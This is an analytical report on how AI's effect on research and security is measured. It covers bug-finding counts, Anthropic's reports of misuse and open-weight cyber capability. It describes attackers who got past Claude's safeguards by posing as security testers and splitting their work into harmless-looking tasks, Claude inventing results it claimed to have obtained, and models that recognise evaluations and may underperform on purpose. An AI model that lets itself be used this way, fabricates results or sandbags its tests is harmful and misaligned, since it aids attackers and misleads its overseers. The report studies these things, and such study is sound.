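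The Genesis Mission's main target is to double American research productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, the official in charge, said the target covers the country's entire "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine" in Nextgov/FCW's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). A year after the launch, Zhang (2026) still gave doubling as the aim in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

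Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. Measuring AI's contribution also requires an estimate of how much productivity would have grown without it. Growth of 2% a year, for example, would have raised productivity by 22% over the decade, so AI would need to multiply it by only 1.64 to reach the target.

Deciding what to count is harder, because productivity is output divided by input and research has no agreed unit of output. The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, promises "clear, transparent methods" for assessing productivity gains but does not describe them.

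Individual projects are easier to measure. *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, a set of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory slides about Genesis, lists what will not win funding. The list includes "grand promises without quantitative Phase I baselines" (Phase I is the first stage of funding) and benchmark scores with no measure of a scientific outcome. The slides also tell applicants to ask which ten-year problem they could solve in two years, a fivefold gain.

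Requiring applicants to set a baseline before the work starts is better than estimating one afterwards, as Sandia did for Aires Tide. Applicants still have a reason to choose a slow baseline, though, and other things will change during the project. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. If all of them recorded comparable figures and reported their failures, they would provide much better evidence than one successful vehicle.

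### Agents at the laboratories

The Department of Energy already uses AI agents across the national laboratories and wants a wider network of them, according to Dille (2026) in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the third weapons laboratory, researchers have developed agents that set up, run and troubleshoot programs on supercomputers. The laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes people guiding these agents and checking their work.

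The laboratories have publicly demonstrated agents on a design problem in inertial fusion, which aims to release energy by compressing a small amount of fuel until its atoms fuse. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed mainly at Livermore and has co-authors from Los Alamos and Sandia. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*, a designer gave the system a hand-drawn diagram and a request in ordinary language, and it prepared the simulation, ran thousands of variations and produced a new design.

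Computers could run thousands of simulations long before language models existed. The agents now also turn a request into a simulation and decide what to try next. To measure how much this helps, the laboratories could give experienced designers the same request and computing time. The laboratories would also need to build and test the best designs from both groups, because a design that works well in a simulation may fail in an experiment.

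As of April 2026, Los Alamos was planning a test of this kind for Prospero, a language model it had trained on 1.3 million fusion documents. Gibson (2026), in *When AI meets fusion*, reports that experts had tested the model on questions about the field. For the "ultimate test", the model will design a new experiment, scientists will carry it out, and they will then ask the model to improve on the result.

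Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's slides recommend giving agents more autonomy only as evidence of their reliability accumulates, and keeping a record of every serious run, including the plan, errors, human corrections and outcome. Such records would show how often agents need help and how often they fail but, like the AI companies' logs, not how long people would have taken without agents.

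### Measuring secret work

Williams, who has described his role in Genesis as running "the dark side" of it, writes that the AI model behind Aires Tide runs on classified computers with no connection to outside networks. He says only the US government can see what it produces there. More of this work is moving to systems that outsiders cannot see. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that NNSA authorised its first cloud system for secret weapons data in June 2026.

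Secrecy can bias the public evidence in either direction. NNSA may have publicised Aires Tide because it went unusually well, in which case typical gains are smaller. But the agency may be unable to discuss its most important uses of AI. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of the 26 research challenges the Department of Energy published for Genesis concern nuclear weapons and national security. Outsiders therefore cannot treat one vehicle as representative, or infer from a lack of public results that AI has achieved little.

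NNSA also has a reason to make its progress look impressive. Williams argues that the ability to field new weapons quickly discourages rivals from seeking an advantage, and that showing competence in production is part of deterrence. A claim of sevenfold speed helps with this even if it is inaccurate. Rival governments presumably know this and will discount the claim unless they have intelligence that supports it.

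Some of the missing evidence could be published safely. NNSA has already released a cost ratio. A breakdown of working hours into design, manufacturing and review would reveal little about the vehicle. For figures that must stay secret, auditors with security clearances could examine the records and publish only their estimate of AI's share, much as METR did with Anthropic's confidential data.

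## Records of real use: software flaws, espionage and a missile programme

Software makers have published more than the weapons laboratories about how AI helped them. In April 2026 the Firefox team fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in most months of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the team found 271 of them with Mythos Preview, which had just become the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

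### Where Firefox's bugs came from

Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 on Firefox's code, but they raised too many false alarms. The newer system lets a model write and run a test to demonstrate a bug before reporting it. Engineers ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file, then removed duplicate reports and decided what to fix. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

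Besides the 271 bugs, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla's staff found another 111. Roughly a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models and a third from older methods. AI therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or four in five. The other 78 or so are about three times a normal month's total, perhaps partly because outside researchers now use AI too.

This baseline is better than most because it covers the same software before and after the change, but Mozilla changed its tools and staffing as well as its model. In February, Anthropic searched Firefox with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla recognised 22 security flaws among them, 14 of high severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The later total of 271 is about 12 times as many, but Mozilla had built its own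 search system in the meantime. Mozilla could measure how much the new model added by running both models through that system on the same version of the code.

April's total also includes bugs that had built up over many years, one of them 15 years old and another 20. Once Mozilla has cleared this backlog, the monthly count should fall, even if AI still finds nearly every new bug.

### What counts as a serious flaw

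Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla bases the rating on how the program crashes and doesn't usually build a working attack to check. An attacker would normally have to combine several bugs to take over someone's computer, because Firefox isolates web pages from the rest of the machine.

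The number of flaws reported also depends on the unit used to count them. Security researchers often count CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of flaws, but a single CVE can cover many bugs. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in this version of Firefox under three CVEs.

The results were less dramatic for curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In May 2026 its developers received a Mythos Preview report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his team accepted only one, of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. But other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone by the time Mythos Preview searched the code. Mythos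 Preview therefore added little to the large gain curl had already had from AI.

The next curl release fixed a record 18 flaws, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Fourteen were of low severity and four of medium. A later release fixed nine, and Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more for October. These three releases account for 49 flaws, compared with 188 in all the years before. Only one of the 49 was of high severity, and curl had published two high-severity flaws since 2021. The total rose sharply, but one serious flaw is too few to show whether serious flaws had become more common.

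Deciding what counts as a vulnerability can change a tool's apparent accuracy just as much. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a batch of 45 AI-reported findings. His team judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. So 91% of the tool's findings were correct if any real bug counts, but only 11% were if the bug must be a vulnerability.

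### Thirty-eight thousand candidates and 629 patches

Anthropic has been searching open-source software on a much larger scale. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
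| Known to be patched | 629 |

The security firms reproduce each finding they review and assess how serious it is. They judged 94% to be valid, but Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious, so the rate may differ for the other 31,590. "Valid" also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers may never fix. Maintainers received 3,225 findings without this review.

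Mythos Preview was better at finding bugs than at rating their severity. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 91% of them to be real, but only 62% to be high or critical. According to the same update, about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

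Anthropic considers the number of patches a slower but more reliable guide to impact than the number of valid findings. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%), according to figures reproduced by Openwall (2026), a security project that hosts mailing lists. By November the share had doubled to 12%. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. curl's team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to rest. Anthropic may also miss some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them.

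Companies that fix their own code can patch flaws faster than volunteer projects can. Customers of Anthropic's security product used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In volunteer projects, AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them, so the number found greatly overstates the gain in security so far.

Even the number of patches does not show how many attacks they prevented. A bug that nobody had noticed for 20 years might have stayed hidden for another 20, or an attacker with a similar model might have found it the next month.

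### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers have no reason to publish such figures, so outsiders depend heavily on reports from the companies whose models attackers use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

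The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then explored networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained, mostly without help.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. People made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's summary of the report. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. A day after publishing the summary, Anthropic corrected its statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

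Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to check its account or detect the attackers. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared such traces privately. Beaumont also said the group's techniques were available off the shelf. Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed the announcement as a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

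Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up. Much hacking was automated long before language models. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, which people can also run without AI.

### Why 90% of the work is not 90% of the harm

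The 80% to 90% estimate leaves out the work of building the software that directed Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people had done it. The estimate also includes wasted effort, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Such mistakes add to the amount of work AI does, and people then have to check it.

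Even a perfect measure of AI's share of the work would not show how much harm AI added, because that depends on what the group would have done without it. Suppose AI did 90% of the work and the group broke into five of its 30 targets. To estimate the added harm, we would still need to know how many targets the group would have broken into without AI.

| What the group would have done without AI | Intrusions without AI | Intrusions added by AI |
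|---|---|---|
| Used ten times as many people on the same targets | 5 | 0 |
| Used the same people on three targets, with the same success rate | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Cancelled the operation | 0 | 5 |

Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. A large state can probably find ten hackers for an operation it cares about, which makes the first row plausible. In that case, AI would have saved labour without adding intrusions to this campaign. But the people it freed might have attacked someone else, and that harm would not appear in Anthropic's records.

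The campaign is stronger evidence of what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift. An operator who spends ten minutes reviewing every four hours of Claude's work could in principle supervise 24 such tasks at once, though checking for invented results would reduce that number.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines uplift as a boost in capability, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", though these are different quantities. Some of the report's later cases leave little doubt about the harm. In one, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But the collective was known for large data thefts, and Anthropic notes that criminals already searched the internet for ways into networks before AI,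 so only part of the damage can count as uplift.

### A missile programme in Yemen

The same report describes a group in northern Yemen working on three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to travel more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Anthropic found that the group used Claude Code "in place of human software engineers" to develop guidance and control software. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's work.

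Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so no single session showed the whole plan. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it had linked to the group and shared information with public and private partners.

The group test-fired a guided rocket. Members returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong, so Anthropic believes the test failed. It has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. One failed test is weak evidence of how useful Claude was, since new rockets often fail and the cause may have had nothing to do with the software.

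Anthropic did not quantify the uplift. It concluded that the people in this case and three similar ones already had expertise in the weapons they were working on and access to the hardware. Claude's main contribution was therefore programming labour, which might save some money for a state with thousands of engineers but could determine whether a project goes ahead for a small group that cannot recruit programmers.

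Klein made a different comparison in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), saying that models a year earlier would have been worse at improving software for drones or missiles. Anthropic's own tests support this claim of progress. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a drone guidance task in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 20% of attempts, and the weakest model in less than 1%. But the task was run entirely in simulation, and it compared models only with one another, not with engineers. Anthropic adds that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint on weapons development.

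The security expert Bruce Schneier expects more such cases because AI spreads expertise (Schneier 2026, *Using AI for Weapons Development*). Clive Robinson, a commenter on the post, countered that university rocket clubs already build comparable guidance systems without AI. This is a reasonable objection to treating the rocket software as a breakthrough, but it is less convincing for a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres.

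Anthropic acknowledges that it could see little of the programme. It had only the group's side of the work with Claude, and could not observe the workshop, the group's other suppliers or any engineers who never used Claude.

### What companies can and cannot see

Users often combine models from several sources. A Chinese researcher in another of Anthropic's cases built software for planning attacks on air defences while running a separate model on an internal network. A platform serving biologists automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude's share of such a project could be small even if Anthropic's logs are long, or the most dangerous work could be happening where Anthropic can't see it.

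The cases that companies detect may also differ from those they miss. Suppose 100 careless users and 20 careful ones misuse a model, and the company catches half of the careless users but only 5% of the careful ones. It would catch 50 careless users and one careful one, so careful users would make up 2% of its cases but 17% of all misusers. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is large, but it includes only accounts that Anthropic's own filters and investigators had caught.

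The most capable states may be missing from these records. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese government hackers would use an American company's model when they could build their own and avoid detection. She suggested they may have wanted to be noticed.

Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. Such cases can warn people about new methods, but they can't show how common those methods are. A rise in reported cases can also result from better detection. Anthropic says it has seen new categories of misuse since November 2025, including conventional weapons work, but it may have found more of this work because its investigators looked harder, not because there was more of it.

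Anthropic may benefit from making its models seem powerful, as Card's criticism implies. But Anthropic also reports that attackers got past its safeguards, which is embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety. This makes the basic facts in its reports more believable than the claims about their importance.

Unlike trials, these records still provide evidence that real attackers and weapons developers chose to use AI. They can also provide that evidence early. Governments and United Nations panels have usually learned about secret weapons programmes from recovered hardware, while Anthropic saw the Yemeni group's software during development.

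These groups kept using Claude, but that does not prove it helped them. Attackers could misjudge its value, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

Banning a group comes closest to an experiment because it takes the AI away. If the group's work then slowed sharply, that would be good evidence of uplift. But the operator of the biology platform regained access to Claude within days, and the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked offline without it. A ban also stops the company from seeing what the group does, so only an intelligence agency watching by other means could tell whether the work slowed.

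## How long leading cyber capability stays in few hands

Banning a user works only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published), remove its safeguards and run it where no company can see how they use it. Controls on the most capable closed models therefore keep an ability in few hands only until an open-weight model has the same ability.

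### Counting the months

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It gives an open-weight model the same tests as earlier closed models, finds the closed model with about the same results, and counts the months between the two releases.

Suppose the best closed models scored 40% in January, 50% in April and 65% in July. An open-weight model that scored 51% in September would lag by about five months. One that scored 57%, roughly halfway between the April and July models, could lag by anywhere from two to five months. The spacing between releases limits how precise the measure can be.

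In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The most capable open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

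Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber tasks even when new. So DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on that range must be more than seven months.

The evidence that the lag has shrunk comes mostly from the short tasks, because GLM-5.2's lag on the range is still within the older span of six to ten months. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls on a range because one step is too hard or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

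The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities again matched those of Opus 4.6, but its overall abilities matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A lag measured in cyber operations may therefore be a poor guide to the lag in science or military planning.

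### A dollar a run

AISI also found that the open-weight models were cheaper, at developers' advertised prices, than the closed models they had matched on the short tasks.

| Model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Average per task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

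An attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be 97%. But more runs don't help if the model can never get past a required step.

An attacker who wants privacy may have to pay more than these prices. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At one byte per parameter, it would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people would have to rent machines or pay a company to host the model, and a hosting company can monitor its customers.

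### Months behind and ability behind

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not achieve the test's most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws, while the top American models achieved it for an average of 20.

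Kimi K3 was far less capable than the leading models, but it may not have been many months behind them. Its 17 steps are close to the 16 or so that Opus 4.6, released in February, might reach with the same token budget, which suggests a lag of about five months. Measured by the first completed attack, the lag is about three months, because Claude Mythos Preview first completed the range in April. The gap in ability was wide despite the short lag because the leading models had improved sharply that spring.

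AISI's time horizons show more generally how a model can be fewer months behind but further behind in capability. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every 8 months, they can complete tasks 2.4 times as long as a model ten months behind can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as a model only seven months behind can. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier models but that "the months are denser now".

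The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at exploits because it was distilled, or trained on another model's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer who trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. This is plausible, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into exploits. If distillation is the explanation, safeguards on closed models slow down developers who copy them as well as users. A developer can get around this by training its model directly on cyber tasks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

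### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with a June model

In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the spring's jump. By October one had matched it, at least on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's newer model with an Anthropic model from June on three ranges better protected than The Last Ones.

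The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no passwords, and its only target is a website with a deliberate weakness. In the third range, Zero Energy, AISI planted no route for models to find. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results.

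| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These samples are too small to show that the models are equally good. With three successes in ten, a model's true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Average progress is better evidence because it uses information from every attempt. On Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of 23 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. Both models failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so it can't rank them against each other, but OpenAI's Astra models solved it.

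Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 in total for each success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. AISI gave no figure for Mythos 5, so July's cost comparison cannot be extended to these two models.

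Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, but Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. AISI's comparison did not test exploit development separately, so the model may be further behind in that skill than in attacking whole networks. Someone with the weights might be able to restore some of that ability with further training.

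### Why one model can have several lags

The measured lag can vary greatly with the choice of test. In CAISI's results for models from 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4 on one cyber benchmark (49.5 against 46.9) and far lower on another (42.2 against 66.7). Similarly, in August 2026, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both at developing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

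Saturated tests make the lag look too short. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, and four other models scored between 97% and 100%. A lag estimated from such a test would be near zero whatever the real difference between the models.

Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into getting the best from each model. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% higher when CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. The same model can also get different scores on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. That difference is more than a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

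Testers usually measure a model around its release, but people can keep improving an open-weight model for as long as they like. A lag measured in the first week may therefore be longer than one measured a few months later, even if the developer does nothing more.

Researchers also have to decide which dates to count. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, at least three answers are reasonable:

- about four and a half months, from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the day Moonshot's customers could first use Kimi K3.1 Pro online
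- nearly five months, if the count runs to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights
- about six months or more, if it starts with Mythos Preview in April, since Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better on cyber benchmarks

Anthropic restricts access to both Mythos models, so most people, including most criminals, could not freely use their cyber capability on either release date. AISI and CAISI also switched off the closed models' safeguards in their joint tests. An open-weight model may be the first chance for someone without special access to use such capability without restrictions.

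The measured lag is shorter than the real lead when developers use a model privately before releasing it. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally until May and then releases it, and an open-weight model matches it in October. The measured lag is five months, but the company had the capability nine months before the public could download a comparable model. If the company never released its model, outsiders would have no release date to count from. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, which shows that such private leads can matter.

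Open-weight developers can hold models back as well. Axios reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Such delays make the public wait longer, but the developer and any government it works with already have the model.

### What defenders gain from open weights

A short lag also brings the benefits of open-weight models sooner. People can run an open-weight model without sending private data to its developer, adapt it to their own needs and rely on it not to change or disappear. A model that didn't change would have helped the researcher described earlier, whose experiment suffered when a company updated its model partway through. Some safety research also requires access to a model's weights.

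Defenders have already used these models for work that closed ones blocked. Axios reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high severity or critical, and it offers to scan code for maintainers of free software. Volunteer projects can also afford to run checks at $0.28 a task that would be expensive with a leading closed model.

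The same low price and lack of refusals help attackers. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more depends partly on how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities the models find.

### What four to seven months is worth

The lag gives defenders time to prepare for a capability before everyone has it. They benefit most if they can use the leading closed models during that time to find flaws in their own systems. Restricting a model to a few trusted partners keeps it away from attackers, but it also prevents many defenders from using it to prepare.

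Preparation was far from complete when the most recent period ended. As far as Anthropic knew, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to them by 2 November, two days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Larger organisations move faster. The head of the NCSC says that big technology companies are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a patch protects only those who install it, and a hospital or factory can take much longer to install a patch than a software company takes to write it.

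Using AI to respond to attacks may take longer still. Martin reports that an NCSC official warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a target's computer, but a company may have to stop work if its own defensive agent crashes one of its computers.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so if the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy between March and June 2027. According to Martin, the NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's leading closed ones in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's arrival on schedule gives this forecast some support, but it is only one case, and Zero Energy may need skills that are harder to copy.

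The lag limits how long a state whose companies lead can expect to keep its advantage over countries that depend on published models. A well-resourced rival may catch up sooner by training a model it never publishes or by stealing the leader's. The state's lead may also be longer than the public record suggests if its companies are holding back better models, so neither government can infer the other's position from the lag alone.

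An advantage can also outlast the lead that produced it. A state that used a six-month lead to break into a rival's networks would keep that access after open-weight models caught up, until the rival found and removed the intruder.

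## Who decides that a capability matters to national security

A lead in AI affects policy only when somebody decides it is large enough to act on. Companies often make this decision using capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance at which a developer or government commits to act. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had both reached "Critical", its highest threshold for cybersecurity.

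### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. The first is that the model can find flaws unknown to a program's makers and turn them into working attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

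GPT-5.6, released in July, fell short of the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's system card, it could find flaws and build parts of attacks, but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach this level.

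Precautions make sense when a company "cannot rule out" an ability, because it is much easier for a test to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Showing that a model lacks an ability may also be getting harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than it used to be.

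The evidence OpenAI described in September concerned GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 had scored 32% on the same test in July. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that version, GPT-6 Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into a working attack on each.

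| Condition | Published evidence | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system | Whether two systems count as "many", and how much the experts contributed |
| Carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Both Astra models' success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network | The models' head start, and the absence of human defenders |

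The condition rules out human intervention, but OpenAI's summary of its finding rules out only a person "guiding each step". If an expert picked a promising target and corrected the model once, the result would fit the summary but not the condition.

Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition. According to Thesis9, AISI concluded that the Astra models could plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. This is useful support from outside OpenAI, but AISI published it two weeks after the November rating. AISI also did not test GPT-6.2 Sol, one of the two models OpenAI rated.

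Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which is a reason to doubt that the model met the second condition. The rating could still be correct, because meeting either condition is enough. "Hardened" has no standard meaning, so OpenAI could make the condition clearer by naming example systems and the protections they must have switched on.

Neither condition measures uplift, because neither compares the model with what people can do without it. Some of OpenAI's other thresholds include that comparison, such as its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same cyber rating, but OpenAI found that only Astra had reached the self-improvement threshold, so models with the same cyber rating can differ in how much they speed up research.

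### Who can use the full model

OpenAI released both models despite the Critical rating. It limits what most customers can do with them and gives wider access to approved security workers through a programme called Daybreak.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the programme's two tiers as they stood in August. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual filters on cyber requests, while Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber for work such as checking whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber because GPT-5.6 Sol refused some legitimate requests even with the filters off.

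OpenAI planned to open advanced cyber work with GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers first, then to Daybreak Blue. Thesis9 reports that only a smaller group of approved users can get the more permissive version of GPT-6.2, and that OpenAI still monitors them.

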